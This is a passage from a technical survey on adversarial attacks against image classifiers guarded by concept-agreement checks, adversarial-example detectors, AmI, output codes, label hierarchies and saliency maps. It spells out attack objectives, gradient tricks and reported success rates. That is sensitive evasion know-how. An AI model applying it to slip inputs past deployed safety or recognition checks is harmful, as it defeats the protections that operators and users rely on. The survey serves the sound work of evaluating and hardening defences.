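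In each of these 660 cases, the concept head makes exactly the 16 mistakes that match the wrong label. If each concept independently had a 50% chance of matching a wrong label, all 16 would match in about one error in 65,000. The concepts clearly don't act as 16 separate obstacles. The concept head and the label layer use the same internal numbers, so when those numbers resemble the ones a dog image produces, both outputs tend to indicate a dog.

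Adding concepts helps only a little. With one concept for every group of three classes, changing one class code to another takes 56 flips instead of 16. Nanda and colleagues' rounded figures imply that about half of the errors still pass in this version, a drop of less than ten percentage points.

Some of the accepted errors are understandable. In the survey, people saw each picture for one second and chose among the ten classes. They were right 84% of the time on accepted errors, compared with 92% on pictures that the network labelled correctly and the check accepted. The accepted errors were about as hard for people as the pictures the check rejected, but people still usually chose the right class, so most of these pictures aren't hopelessly ambiguous.

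These errors undermine the argument that falsifying many concepts must be hard because there are many of them. The claim therefore has to depend on the measured distances alone, and those come from a single, loosely tuned search. The errors don't prove that a small perturbation can pass the check, because a correctly labelled cat may be far from any picture that the network mistakes for a dog, and an attacker has to cover that distance.

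### The authors' caveats and later research

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is empirical, without theoretical guarantees, and they advise care before using the method where mistakes could seriously affect people's lives. They leave several questions to future research, including how the number of concepts affects robustness and what changes if the concept head and the classifier are trained together. They trained all their networks from scratch, so the results don't cover the now common practice of building a classifier on a large pretrained network. They add that a single set of concepts per class ignores variety within the class, and that concepts without names may not suit other explanatory purposes.

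There seems to be no peer-reviewed version of the paper, no independent replication and no later attack on this check. The lead author, Nanda, appears to have moved on to other subjects. No chapter of his dissertation is about the check, and the robustness research he highlights on his website appeared at conferences in 2022 and 2023.

Later papers on related systems don't fill the gap. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* tries to change the outputs of some classifiers while preserving those of others, with each classifier trained separately on a different concept. It also notes that when two concepts are correlated, an attack on one inevitably affects the other. Such correlations could help an attacker pass the check if both concepts must change, or hinder the attack if one must stay fixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) studies concept bottleneck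 models and self-explaining networks, which have no separate agreement check. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes looking for inputs that violate concept-based rules, whereas a joint attack needs inputs that satisfy them.

A replication would need little equipment. Nanda and colleagues used public datasets and fairly common network designs, and they say their code can run with as little as 500 megabytes of graphics memory. An ordinary computer could handle the nine targeted attacks per picture, the search over the weight of the concept term and the final shrinking step.

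## Attacks by others that change label and evidence together

Without a replication, the closest evidence comes from attacks on checks closely related to the ten-class ones. Attacks defeated most of these related checks, in some cases with perturbations much smaller than those Nanda and colleagues report.

A joint attack needs a wrong label, evidence that fits it, and a small perturbation. It also needs a search that keeps making progress on both the label and the evidence. A search can use up all of the allowed perturbation making the wrong label more certain while one concept stays on the wrong side of its boundary. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this *perturbation waste* in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

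### Searching for two things at once

With only the label to change, an attacker can fix a limit on the perturbation and push the loss as far as possible within it. PGD handles this easily because the permitted region has a simple shape. The pictures that a check accepts form a complicated region, and PGD has no easy way to project onto it. Most attackers therefore add the two goals together and minimise

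L_label(x′, t) + λ · g(x′).

Here t is the wrong label the attacker wants, L_label is low when the network predicts t, and g is positive if the check rejects x′ and negative if it accepts x′. If the weight λ is too small, the search neglects the check. If λ is too large, the search may stay with the original label, whose evidence already fits. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that the attacker can't know the right value in advance, and that the value has to suit both the start and the end of the search. In the worst case, no single value does. (The joint attack of Nanda and colleagues is a sum of this kind with both weights fixed at one.)

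*Selective gradient descent* removes the weight. At each step, the attacker checks the network's current label. If it isn't t yet, the step follows the gradient of the label loss. Otherwise, the step follows the gradient of g. This way, the attacker never works on a goal it has already met. The attacker also never adds the two gradients, so it doesn't matter if one is much larger than the other.

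This method struggles when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, since each step towards one goal undoes the previous step towards the other. *Orthogonal gradient descent* removes the part of each step that does the undoing. If a is the gradient for the goal the attacker is working on and b is the gradient for the other goal, the step follows

a − [(a · b) / (b · b)] b.

This direction is at right angles to b, so a small step along it leaves the other goal almost unchanged.

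Suppose the directions towards the two goals are 150° apart and every step has length 1. A plain step gains 1 on its own goal and loses 0.87 on the other, so two alternating steps gain only 0.13 on each. With the correction, each step gains 0.5 on its own goal and loses nothing on the other, so two steps gain 0.5 on each, nearly four times as much.

In this flat example, both methods move in the same overall direction. The correction reduces the number of steps, but not the distance the attack must cover. An attack that stops after a fixed number of steps may therefore succeed only with the correction.

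*Multi-concept adversarial attacks* also describes recalculating the weights at every step to make the combined gradient as short as possible. The resulting direction improves all the goals at once if any direction does. For simplicity, the experiments use preset weights instead, so the weights still have to be chosen. The goals need some balancing even when each concept has its own network. In one test, an ordinary attack on a gender classifier also cut the accuracy of a separate glasses classifier from 98.69% to 88.42%.

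An attacker could adapt these methods to a check with 45 concepts by letting g count only the concepts that don't yet match. Once the label had changed, the whole step would go to the remaining mismatches. Avoiding changes to the other concepts is harder. A picture with 3,072 pixel values has many directions at right angles to 44 gradients, but the pairwise concepts may all depend on about ten class-like features. If so, removing the parts of a step that affect the other concepts could leave almost nothing.

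### Four detectors that fell to these searches

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that had passed their designers' tests. Two of them resemble designs that compare a label with a list of concepts, though none of the four makes that comparison. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector runs the picture through a second network, which first applies a wavelet transform, and rejects the picture if the second network's prediction differs too much from the main network's. Dense Layer Analysis trains a small classifier on the main network's internal activations, which a concept head also uses.

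During training, the honeypot defence plants patterns in the network that lure attacks towards perturbations its detector recognises. The steganalysis detector looks for unnatural differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table shows the share of targeted attacks that succeeded with each detector's threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered pictures. The limits on attack size use the L-infinity norm, and the designers' figures are for the smaller limit.

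| Detector | Designers' own attack | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 | Selective, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 100% | not run |

Even with detector thresholds strict enough to reject half of all unaltered pictures, the better of the two attacks succeeded 62% to 98% of the time at the larger limit.

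Neither method is always better. Selective descent was more than twice as successful as orthogonal descent against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller limit. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack without first studying the defence. Better handling of two gradients may not explain all of the improvement over the first column, because the designers' attacks may have had other weaknesses.

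All the detectors except the steganalysis one used CIFAR-10, which allows a rough comparison with the agreement check. An L-infinity change of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 has an L2 size of at most 0.55. Nanda and colleagues report a mean joint distance of 5.31, or about 2.7 on the 0-to-1 scale if they measured it after rescaling. The searches beat three detectors, two of them on more than 90% of attempts, with perturbations no more than about a fifth of that distance. A check on 45 concepts may be harder to pass than any of these detectors. But the attack success rate against a defence can rise from 2% to 100% at the same perturbation limit when someone else writes the attack, and the joint distance for the agreement check comes only from its designers.

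*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training detectors on attacked pictures, so that the attacker and the detector improve against each other. This would be a natural extension for the concept head, which learned only from unaltered pictures. The main risk, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), is that the trained model won't withstand a stronger attack if the one used in training often fails to find adversarial examples.

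### Copying the internal features of a real picture

An attacker can avoid having two goals if the label and the concepts come from the same internal numbers. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that imperceptible changes to a picture can make its internal representation mimic that of a different natural picture. For an agreement check, the attacker would choose a guide, a real picture of another class that the check accepts. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), gives the objective as

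minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_guide)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε,

where h returns the internal numbers at a chosen layer. If they match exactly, every later layer returns what it returned for the guide. The label and all 45 concepts then fit each other because they did so in the guide, and the number of concepts makes no difference.

The match doesn't have to be exact. A concept head of one layer computes the raw output for concept i as w_i · h + b_i, and the concept flips when this crosses zero. Let m_i be the distance of the guide's raw output from zero. If the attacked picture's internal numbers are at distance d from the guide's, the raw output differs by at most ‖w_i‖ · d. The concept therefore stays on the right side if

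d < m_i / ‖w_i‖.

If every m_i is 3 and every ‖w_i‖ is 1.5, any match at a distance of less than 2 from its guide passes the concept part of the check. A similar condition applies to the label. An attacker should therefore prefer guides with large margins, and can choose from 45,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures of other classes.

Tramèr and colleagues found this method effective against many defences that detect adversarial examples. It is an obvious attack to try on a frozen classifier with a concept head, although nobody has measured how large a perturbation it would need there. It is less suitable against UnMask, whose part detector has its own internal numbers. The attacker would have to match the guide in both networks, and so would again have to balance two goals.

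### AmI and the people who re-examined it

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao et al., 2018) presents AmI, a defence for face recognition. AmI compares the original network's label with the label from a copy that relies more heavily on facial attributes such as the eyes, nose and mouth.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) explain in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* how AmI builds its copy of the network. It takes a photograph, replaces an attribute such as the nose with another person's, and records which internal neurons change. It then puts the original nose into other people's photographs and records which neurons keep their values. The neurons recorded in both steps are "witnesses" for the nose. The copy strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons. If the copy and the original identify different people, AmI rejects the picture, on the theory that the original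 network wasn't relying on features that people use.

The copy multiplies the value of each witness by

2.15 − e^(−u/β),

where u is the distance of the value above a minimum, in standard deviations, and β is a setting with a default of 60. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. For u = 3, the multiplier is 1.20 with β at 60 and 1.60 with β at 5.

Carlini (2019) ran the first independent test in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* He used an L-infinity limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit, which AmI's designers had given him privately. He picked a wrong identity at random and altered the photograph until the original network assigned that identity with high confidence. He then checked whether AmI's copy gave the same identity, and started again if it didn't. The median number of attempts was 25, and he eventually succeeded with every picture.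 AmI therefore detected 0% of the final pictures, although it rejects 9.9% of unaltered ones.

This result is compatible with AmI stopping most individual attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7%. About 97% of attempts would then fail, even though the attack eventually succeeded on every picture.

Carlini calls the attack oblivious to the defence. The search does ignore AmI, but the attacker uses AmI's answers to choose which picture to keep. An attacker with a private copy of the system can run all the attempts unseen. An attacker who had to submit each picture to a live system would typically trigger about two dozen refusals, which its operators might notice. The attack also counts as successful if it produces any wrong identity, so it doesn't show how hard impersonating a particular person would be.

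Carlini's method of continuing to high confidence and trying again after each failure would be easy to use against the concept head too.

Ma and colleagues could not reproduce AmI's published detection rates with the default setting. They matched the rates only by choosing β separately for each kind of attack.

| Attack | Published detection rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
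|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one choice of target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, another target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Patterned glasses, one choice of target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Patterned glasses, another target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Basic iterative method, similar to PGD | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender has to choose β without knowing which attack will be used, so the published rates overstate what a single β was shown to achieve across all six attacks.

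Ma and colleagues also defend AmI against Carlini's criticism. They generated four pictures that passed AmI with β at 60, and AmI detected all four with β at 5. This is weak support, because the attack selected pictures only for passing at 60. A fair test would let the attacker select pictures that pass at 5.

The lower β also makes AmI reject many pictures that the network identifies correctly, which a test on successful attacks alone can't reveal. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, generated 6,705 pictures with Carlini's code and ran AmI on them with β at 5. AmI rejected all 1,320 pictures that the original network misidentified, but it also rejected 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network identified correctly despite the alterations. The rate may be lower for unaltered photographs, but a system that rejects this many correctly identified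 faces is of little use.

With β at 60, Ma and Ye report results for only 4,264 pictures. The network misidentified 13 of them, and AmI rejected ten of the 13. The setting β doesn't affect the original network, so the share of misidentified pictures should have been about the same in both runs. It was 0.3% in this run and 20% in the other, which means something else differed between them. Both shares are far below Carlini's success with every picture, so the reproduction is weak evidence for or against AmI.

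Ma and Ye also found that the result depended on the operating system and the software library. AmI caught none of four pictures that fooled the face-recognition network under Caffe on Linux, but two of three under PyTorch on Windows. These samples are tiny, and Ma and Ye suspect that the two libraries' versions of the network differ in accuracy. Even so, anyone who tests an agreement check should attack the same version of the model that users will run.

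### Error-correcting output codes

A defence by Verma and Swami (2019) is more like the class codes. Each class has a binary codeword, and a separate classifier predicts each bit from the picture. The system returns the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits. This system resembles a concept bottleneck whose concepts are arbitrary groups of classes. The hope is that a perturbation that fools one classifier will not fool the others, because each has learned a different task. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.031.

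Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the paper also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture solid grey. They traced the problem to the code, which squeezed each classifier's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, and used another layer to turn the results into probabilities. The attack's loss then took a second logarithm. This sequence is numerically unstable and left the attack without usable gradients.

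They removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that compares raw outputs. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then ran five searches from random starting points for each of the nine wrong labels, and counted a success at any step, even if later steps undid it. After these 45 searches per picture, accuracy was under 5%. The joint attack of Nanda and colleagues did not target each wrong label separately and, as far as they report, did not use random restarts.

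Tramèr and colleagues end their analysis by asking readers, as an exercise, whether the defence would be more robust if it returned a label only when all the bits matched a codeword, and otherwise rejected the picture. This is almost exactly the strict ten-class check. They leave the question open, but the geometry allows a rough estimate. If two codewords differ in 16 places, nine flips are enough to make the wrong one closer, while an exact match takes all 16. If the directions that flip each bit are perpendicular and the boundaries are equally distant, the perturbations needed are √9 and √16 times the distance for one flip, so exact matching makes the perturbation a third larger. The increase could be greater if flipping some bits makes others harder to flip.

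*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) describes a later version that trains the whole system together. Under white-box attacks, its accuracy was up to 17.4 percentage points higher than Verma and Swami's on CIFAR-10 and 14.8 points higher on MNIST, with 22.2% more parameters. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the measured accuracy of the baseline defence varied greatly with the attack. They also report that combining their system with adversarial training gives accuracy about 18 points higher than adversarial training alone. Such claims need independent testing, since Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

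### Attacks that respect a label hierarchy

Mahmood and Elhamifar provide the clearest before-and-after comparison for a joint attack. They tested the WordNet hierarchy check on pictures with several labels, using PASCAL-VOC (20 original labels and 15 broader ones) and NUS-WIDE (80 original and 36 broader). In the tests below, the attacker tries to remove one label that the model detects.

The attacker first works out which other labels must be removed with the target label. The attacker must remove the broader labels above the target unless something else in the picture supports them, as in the earlier street scene. The attacker must also remove each detected child of the target unless another detected parent supports it. The attacker repeats these checks until no more labels need to change. The result is a short list of labels that can be removed together without breaking the rules.

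Mahmood and Elhamifar compared four attacks. Two try to remove only the target, and two try to remove the whole list. One attack in each pair also tries to keep every other label unchanged. The table gives the attacks' success rates against ML-GCN, a model that explicitly learns relations among labels. The L-infinity limit, which is the most any pixel value can change, is 0.004, or about one of the 255 brightness steps.

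| Attack | VOC, no check | VOC, local check | VOC, global check | NUS, no check | NUS, local check | NUS, global check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove target | 100% | 62.7% | 28.1% | 100% | 55.9% | 4.8% |
| Remove target, keep the rest | 99.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 97.7% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Remove list | 100% | 95.6% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 80.5% | 15.7% |
| Remove list, keep the rest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

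Without the check, all four attacks succeed about equally often. With the global check, success ranges from 5% to 100%. Keeping the other concepts unchanged badly hurts an attacker who targets only "bicycle", because "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" stay in place, which guarantees a contradiction. For an attacker who removes the whole list, keeping the other concepts unchanged prevents accidental contradictions elsewhere in the hierarchy.

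On two other models, the best attack succeeded on 93% to 99% of pictures, and the check detected none of the successful attacks. Mahmood and Elhamifar also plot results for a range of other limits and report that detection of the best attack stays close to zero.

Nearly every attack succeeds at this limit even before the check, so the results don't measure how much extra distance the check requires. They do show that one brightness step is enough to change the labels and keep them consistent.

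The attacker's task is easier here than with pairwise concepts. Every necessary change is a removal, so the attacker never has to create evidence of a new object. One removal also tends to help with others, because a perturbation that hides a bicycle hides much of the evidence for a vehicle. This would help explain why the simplest attack on PASCAL-VOC passes the local check 62.7% of the time even though it doesn't target that check, although some pictures pass only because another object supports the broader label.

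A larger perturbation can also pass by accident. In one example, an ordinary attack on "bicycle" left "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" in place at perturbation limits below 0.175. Above 0.125, it also disturbed the label "person", which created another contradiction. At 0.225, the largest limit shown, the output was consistent again.

*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) continues this research and reports that adding a loss to keep the remaining labels fixed produces strongly opposed gradients, which weaken the attack. So the opposed directions in the geometric examples also occur in trained networks. They don't necessarily make a defence strong, since the best attack in the table used such a loss and still succeeded almost every time.

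### Rules written in logic

To train a network on logical rules like those of Melacci and colleagues, one needs a number that measures how badly a prediction breaks them. For the rule "every cat is an animal", a common choice is

penalty = p(cat) · (1 − p(animal)).

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "animal" 0.95, the penalty is 0.045. If an attack lowers "animal" to 0.2 and leaves "cat" at 0.9, the penalty rises to 0.72, and the system can reject the picture.

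The network learns from the penalty's gradient during training. An attacker who knows the rules can use the same gradient by adding the penalty to the attack's loss, so that the search avoids contradictions. Melacci and colleagues show how to build an adaptive attack that exploits the rules. They conclude that these rules can help detect adversarial examples effectively, especially if the attacker doesn't know the rules.

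That qualification matters because rules of this kind are hard to keep secret. An attacker can guess that cats are animals, or look up such relations in WordNet, which is public. The pairwise class codes are even easier to reconstruct because they follow mechanically from the list of classes.

An attacker who knows the rules can also choose a wrong label that is easy to reach. Changing "cat" to "dog" leaves "animal" correct, so the rule above adds no work. Changing "cat" to "bicycle" requires removing "animal" and adding "vehicle". Rules about broad categories therefore protect mainly against changes from one category to another, while the strict pairwise codes require 16 flips for every change of label.

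### Why some checks are harder to pass

The defences failed for different reasons, and not all of them apply to the ten-class check. AmI's network distinguishes more than 2,500 people, so an attacker has many wrong labels to try, and an attack that works 2.7% of the time will eventually succeed. With nine wrong labels and one independent attempt at each, the same success rate would beat the check on about 22% of pictures. Random restarts would add more attempts, though they might all fail for the same reason. The concept check may also be easier to pass than AmI, since 59% of the DeepFool pictures on CIFAR-10 passed without any selection.

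Tramèr and colleagues broke the output codes once they repaired the gradients. Nothing suggests that the concept head has the same numerical fault, but the joint attack on it has other weaknesses that could similarly make it miss small perturbations. The hierarchy check failed because an attacker could satisfy it with a short list of removals. The strict ten-class check prevents this by also requiring the new class's concepts, but the lenient CIFAR-100 check does not.

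Constraints have worked better outside image recognition. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, studied network intrusion and phishing data, where some combinations of input values can't occur. For example, certain flags exist only in TCP connections, so a UDP connection can't have them. Sheatsley and colleagues learned such rules from the data and found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke them.

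They then gave the attacker the rules. A logic solver changed each example that broke the rules until the example obeyed them or no more changes were allowed. Valid attacks were still much harder to produce, and in one experiment enforcing the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

These rules restrict the input itself, and many of the input's values are categories, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount. An agreement check restricts only what the network computes from the picture. Any combination of pixel values is a possible picture, and an attacker can adjust thousands of pixels slightly to change the label and the concepts together.

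## Attacks that move only the label or only the evidence

An attacker can alter a picture so that only the label or only the concept evidence changes. An agreement check is meant to catch such pictures, but whether it does depends on how closely the network ties the evidence to the label and how many mismatches the check allows.

### Changing the concepts and keeping the label

A concept bottleneck model should resist attacks that change only the concepts, at least on paper, because it computes the label from the concepts and nothing else. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues attacked such models anyway. Their attacker alters the picture, uses the model's gradients, and tries to

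maximise the change in the concepts, subject to label(x + δ) = label(x) and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

*Concept erasure* lowers the score of a detected concept below 0.5, *concept introduction* raises the scores of absent concepts above 0.5, and *concept confounding* does both at once. The search follows the gradient of a weighted sum of two terms, one that changes the concept scores and one that keeps the label the same.

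The experiments used 500 test pictures from each of three datasets, excluding any with a wrong label or poor concept predictions. ConceptMNIST pairs pictures of handwritten digits with 12 concepts, ten of the form "is a 4" and two for curved and straight lines. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The third dataset contains knee X-rays with ten graded signs of arthritis. In this dataset, a concept counts as erased if its value changes by more than 2.

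The models also differed in how they were trained. Joint training fits the concept and label parts together, while sequential training finishes the concept part before starting on the label part. Hybrid training fits only the concept part for the first half of training, then the whole model for the second half. The models in the last two rows of the table also include a defence, described below.

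| Training | Digit concepts erased | Bird concepts erased | Knee concepts erased | Bird concepts introduced | Similarity of bird concepts after confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 33% | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 30% | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 31% | 0.25 |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% | 13% | 0.49 |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% | 23% | 0.54 |

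The introduction column gives new concepts as a percentage of those originally present. The last column is the Jaccard similarity between the concepts detected before and after the attack. In the joint model, confounding preserved about 31% of a bird's original concepts.

On the digits, introduction attacks added 114% as many concepts as the jointly trained model had originally detected. A digit normally has two or three concepts, and at most one of the added concepts can be a line, so on average at least one must have been the identity of another digit. So the model could label a picture "6" while its evidence included both "is a 6" and "is a 4". A bottleneck has no separate step that compares the label with the evidence, so it doesn't reject the picture.

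The search, as printed, stops when the label changes, but Sinha and colleagues don't report how often that happened. They also compare their attacks with an "ordinary" one that erased at most 4% of concepts. That attack drops the concept term from the loss and keeps only the term meant to preserve the label, so the comparison is weak evidence of how blind attacks move concepts.

The perturbation sizes are also unclear. The L-infinity limits are 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for X-rays, although the stated objective keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. For erasure, the search takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it can change a pixel value by at most 0.1. A limit of 0.2 would then have no effect, yet raising it to 0.4 increased the erasure rate for birds from 65% to 99%, so at least one of the reported settings must be wrong.

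### False alarms

If a system with an agreement check received these pictures, the label would be right and the evidence wrong. A strict check would reject the prediction, which is a false alarm, but a lenient one might accept it. With 112 concepts and a threshold of 0.98, the check allows two mismatches, so it would not detect one concept erased from otherwise perfect evidence. The user would then get the correct label with slightly false evidence, which can do harm on its own. In the X-ray example, the image keeps its correct grade but gains a high score for bone spurs, which might lead a doctor to order unnecessary treatment.

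Causing a false alarm can be much easier than passing the check with a wrong label. In the strict ten-class scheme of Nanda and colleagues, a joint attack has to flip 16 concepts and the label, but flipping one concept is enough to cause a refusal. If all the boundaries are at distance a and their directions are perpendicular, the joint attack needs a perturbation of size 4.1a or so, while the false alarm needs a perturbation of size a. Adding concepts can make the joint attack harder but not the false alarm, because a false alarm only requires crossing the nearest concept boundary.

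Most measures of a check's robustness don't penalize it for rejecting an altered picture that the classifier still labels correctly. Tramèr's definition, for example, counts such a rejection as a success. That makes sense for a face-recognition gate where a guard can handle rejections, but less sense for a car that has to keep reading road signs.

The defence in the table, *robust concept learning*, addresses false alarms by making concepts harder to move. It uses adversarial training on pictures altered to make the concept predictions as bad as possible. Erasure fell sharply on all three datasets. For birds, the success rate against the defended hybrid model rose only from 23% to 36% when the limit went from 0.2 to 0.5.

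For joint training on birds, the defence raised the share of wrong labels from 19% to 27% and the share of wrong concepts from 13% to 19%, though Sinha and colleagues describe the errors before and after as similar. The benefit against introduction attacks is uncertain, because two of their tables give different figures, 23% and 7%, for the same defended bird model at the same limit. They tested the defended models with the attacks they had already designed, not with attacks adapted to the defence.

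### Changing the label and keeping the concepts

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, tried the reverse. Their main proposal is a set of models in which some information bypasses the concepts on its way to the label, which improves accuracy when training data is scarce. They ran the attack on an ordinary concept bottleneck model. It has to change the label without flipping any concept, so it adds a masking step to PGD:

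1. Compute the change that PGD would make to each pixel value to move the label.
2. Find every concept whose raw output is within 0.1 of zero, the point at which it flips.
3. If the planned change to a pixel value would push one of these concepts closer to flipping, multiply that change by −0.1, so that the value moves slightly the other way.
4. Apply the changes. Stop with a success if the label is now wrong and all the concepts are the same, or with a failure if any concept has flipped.

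They tested the attack on CUB and ConceptShapes. ConceptShapes is a synthetic dataset in which each class is a pair of shapes, such as a triangle and a rectangle, and the concepts describe other properties, such as colour, stripes and thick outlines. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the label without changing any concept prediction.

| Dataset | Success with masking | Success of ordinary PGD |
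|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

On the synthetic pictures, the masking step raised the success rate by only about four percentage points, because a blind attack already left all the concepts unchanged in a quarter to a third of cases. On the bird pictures, masking more than tripled the success rate.

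Opsahl and Antun don't report perturbation sizes, but their settings imply an upper bound, assuming the final runs used the same settings as the preliminary search. For birds, 300 steps of 0.000075 can change a value by at most 0.0225. That is under 6 on the 0–255 brightness scale if they altered ordinary pixel values, or about 1.3 if they altered rescaled ones. So a perturbation well below the common limit of 8/255 changed the label on more than half of the correctly classified birds without flipping any of the 112 concepts.

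An agreement check should reject these pictures, because the concepts still describe the original class. On CUB, a simple model given the true concepts instead of the picture labelled every test bird correctly, so no two species can have the same concept pattern.

The detected concepts are much less reliable. About half of the bird pictures had 15 or more wrong concept predictions, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing, since most concepts are absent from most birds. The joint model of Sinha and colleagues had a similar error rate, 13% of 112 concepts, or about 15 per picture. A check would have to allow around 14 mismatches to accept even half of the correctly labelled birds. If the attacker changed the label to a species that differed from the true one in only ten concepts, such a check could accept the unchanged evidence.

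ConceptShapes has a different limitation, because its pictures sometimes lack properties expected of their class. Each expected property is present with a probability of 98%, so a strict check would reject about 17% of unaltered pictures (1 − 0.98⁹) even if a model detected all nine properties perfectly.

### Information leakage

A bottleneck's label can change without any concept flipping because the model computes the label from graded concept scores, not yes-or-no answers. Any extra information about the class in those scores is called concept leakage or information leakage.

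Suppose a bottleneck has to separate crows from ravens and has one relevant concept, "black wings", which is true of both. If it scored both birds at 0.95, the label layer couldn't distinguish them. Scoring crows at 0.95 and ravens at 0.75 lets the label layer distinguish them, even though both scores still count as "present".

Joint training rewards a model for encoding the species in a concept score. Lowering the "black wings" score for ravens from 0.95 to 0.75 raises their concept loss from 0.05 to 0.29. For CUB, Sinha and colleagues multiply the concept loss by 0.001, so the change adds only about 0.0002 to the weighted concept loss. Being able to tell two equally likely species apart can reduce the label loss by up to 0.69. An attacker can then lower a crow's score to 0.75, which changes the label to "raven" and leaves the evidence at "black wings: present".

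Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label layer would block this attack, since the label could no longer change without a flip. When Opsahl and Antun tried this on the birds, the ordinary bottleneck became substantially less accurate. The accuracy of their hybrid models hardly changed, presumably because the bypass still supplied the missing information. The ordinary bottleneck's loss of accuracy is consistent with leakage but doesn't prove it, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. A score of 0.6 can mean, for example, that a wing is half hidden.

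Leakage can also remain after rounding if the network gets its yes-or-no answers by recognising the class. The usual version of CUB gives every picture of a species the same concepts, decided by majority vote, so a bird whose tail is out of view can still have concepts for the tail. A network can predict these correctly only by recognising the species from the rest of the picture and inferring the tail concepts from the species. A check that compares those concepts with the label is then partly comparing the label with itself.

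The concepts of Nanda and colleagues are an extreme case, because they have no stated meaning apart from the classes that share them. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, their check accepted about 96% of correct labels and 56% of wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a label is correct by only 1.7 (0.96/0.56), from about 7.5:1 to about 12.8:1. If the evidence came from a source that shared fewer of the classifier's mistakes and matched only 5% of wrong labels, the factor would be 19.

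Leakage therefore weakens agreement in two ways. First, graded scores let the label change while the rounded evidence stays the same, which a separate check can catch if the class patterns differ enough. Second, evidence derived from the class changes with the label, so the check finds no mismatch. Sequential training should reduce leakage from the label loss, but not leakage from class-wide concept labels.

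Sinha and colleagues expected jointly trained concepts to be easier to attack, because they are more likely to be spuriously correlated with the label. The erasure results support this on all three datasets, but the confounding results on the X-rays do not, since the average concept moved by 1.06 in the sequential model and only 0.57 in the joint one.

### Changing the label under a saliency map

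Many systems justify a label with a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that mattered most to the decision. It shows where the evidence is, not what it is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, designed an attack called ADV² that picks both the wrong label and the map. The attacker alters the picture and has full access to the classifier and to the program that draws the map. The attack minimises

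L_label(x′, t) + λ · ‖m(x′) − m_target‖²

within an L-infinity limit, where t is the wrong label, m(x′) is the map for the altered picture, and m_target is the map the attacker wants.

They attacked four kinds of map. GRAD measures how strongly each pixel affects the output, and CAM combines the activations of the network's last convolutional layer. RTS trains a second network to produce the map, and MASK searches for the smallest part of the picture whose removal changes the prediction.

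Running PGD on the combined loss often failed, and the attack had to be adapted to each map. For GRAD, the classifier's piecewise linear units make the gradient of the map zero almost everywhere, so the attackers replaced those units with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They also found it much more efficient to attack the label alone for a few hundred steps before adding the map to the loss. Without these changes, the maps might have looked like a strong defence.

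The tests used two classifiers and 1,000 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When the target was the original picture's map, ADV² produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of cases, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. Ordinary PGD succeeded every time. ADV² also kept the maps close to the originals. On one classifier, the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after the attack (their Jaccard similarity) was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 under ordinary PGD. ADV² also worked on a competition-winning model for skin cancer, where the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four maps.

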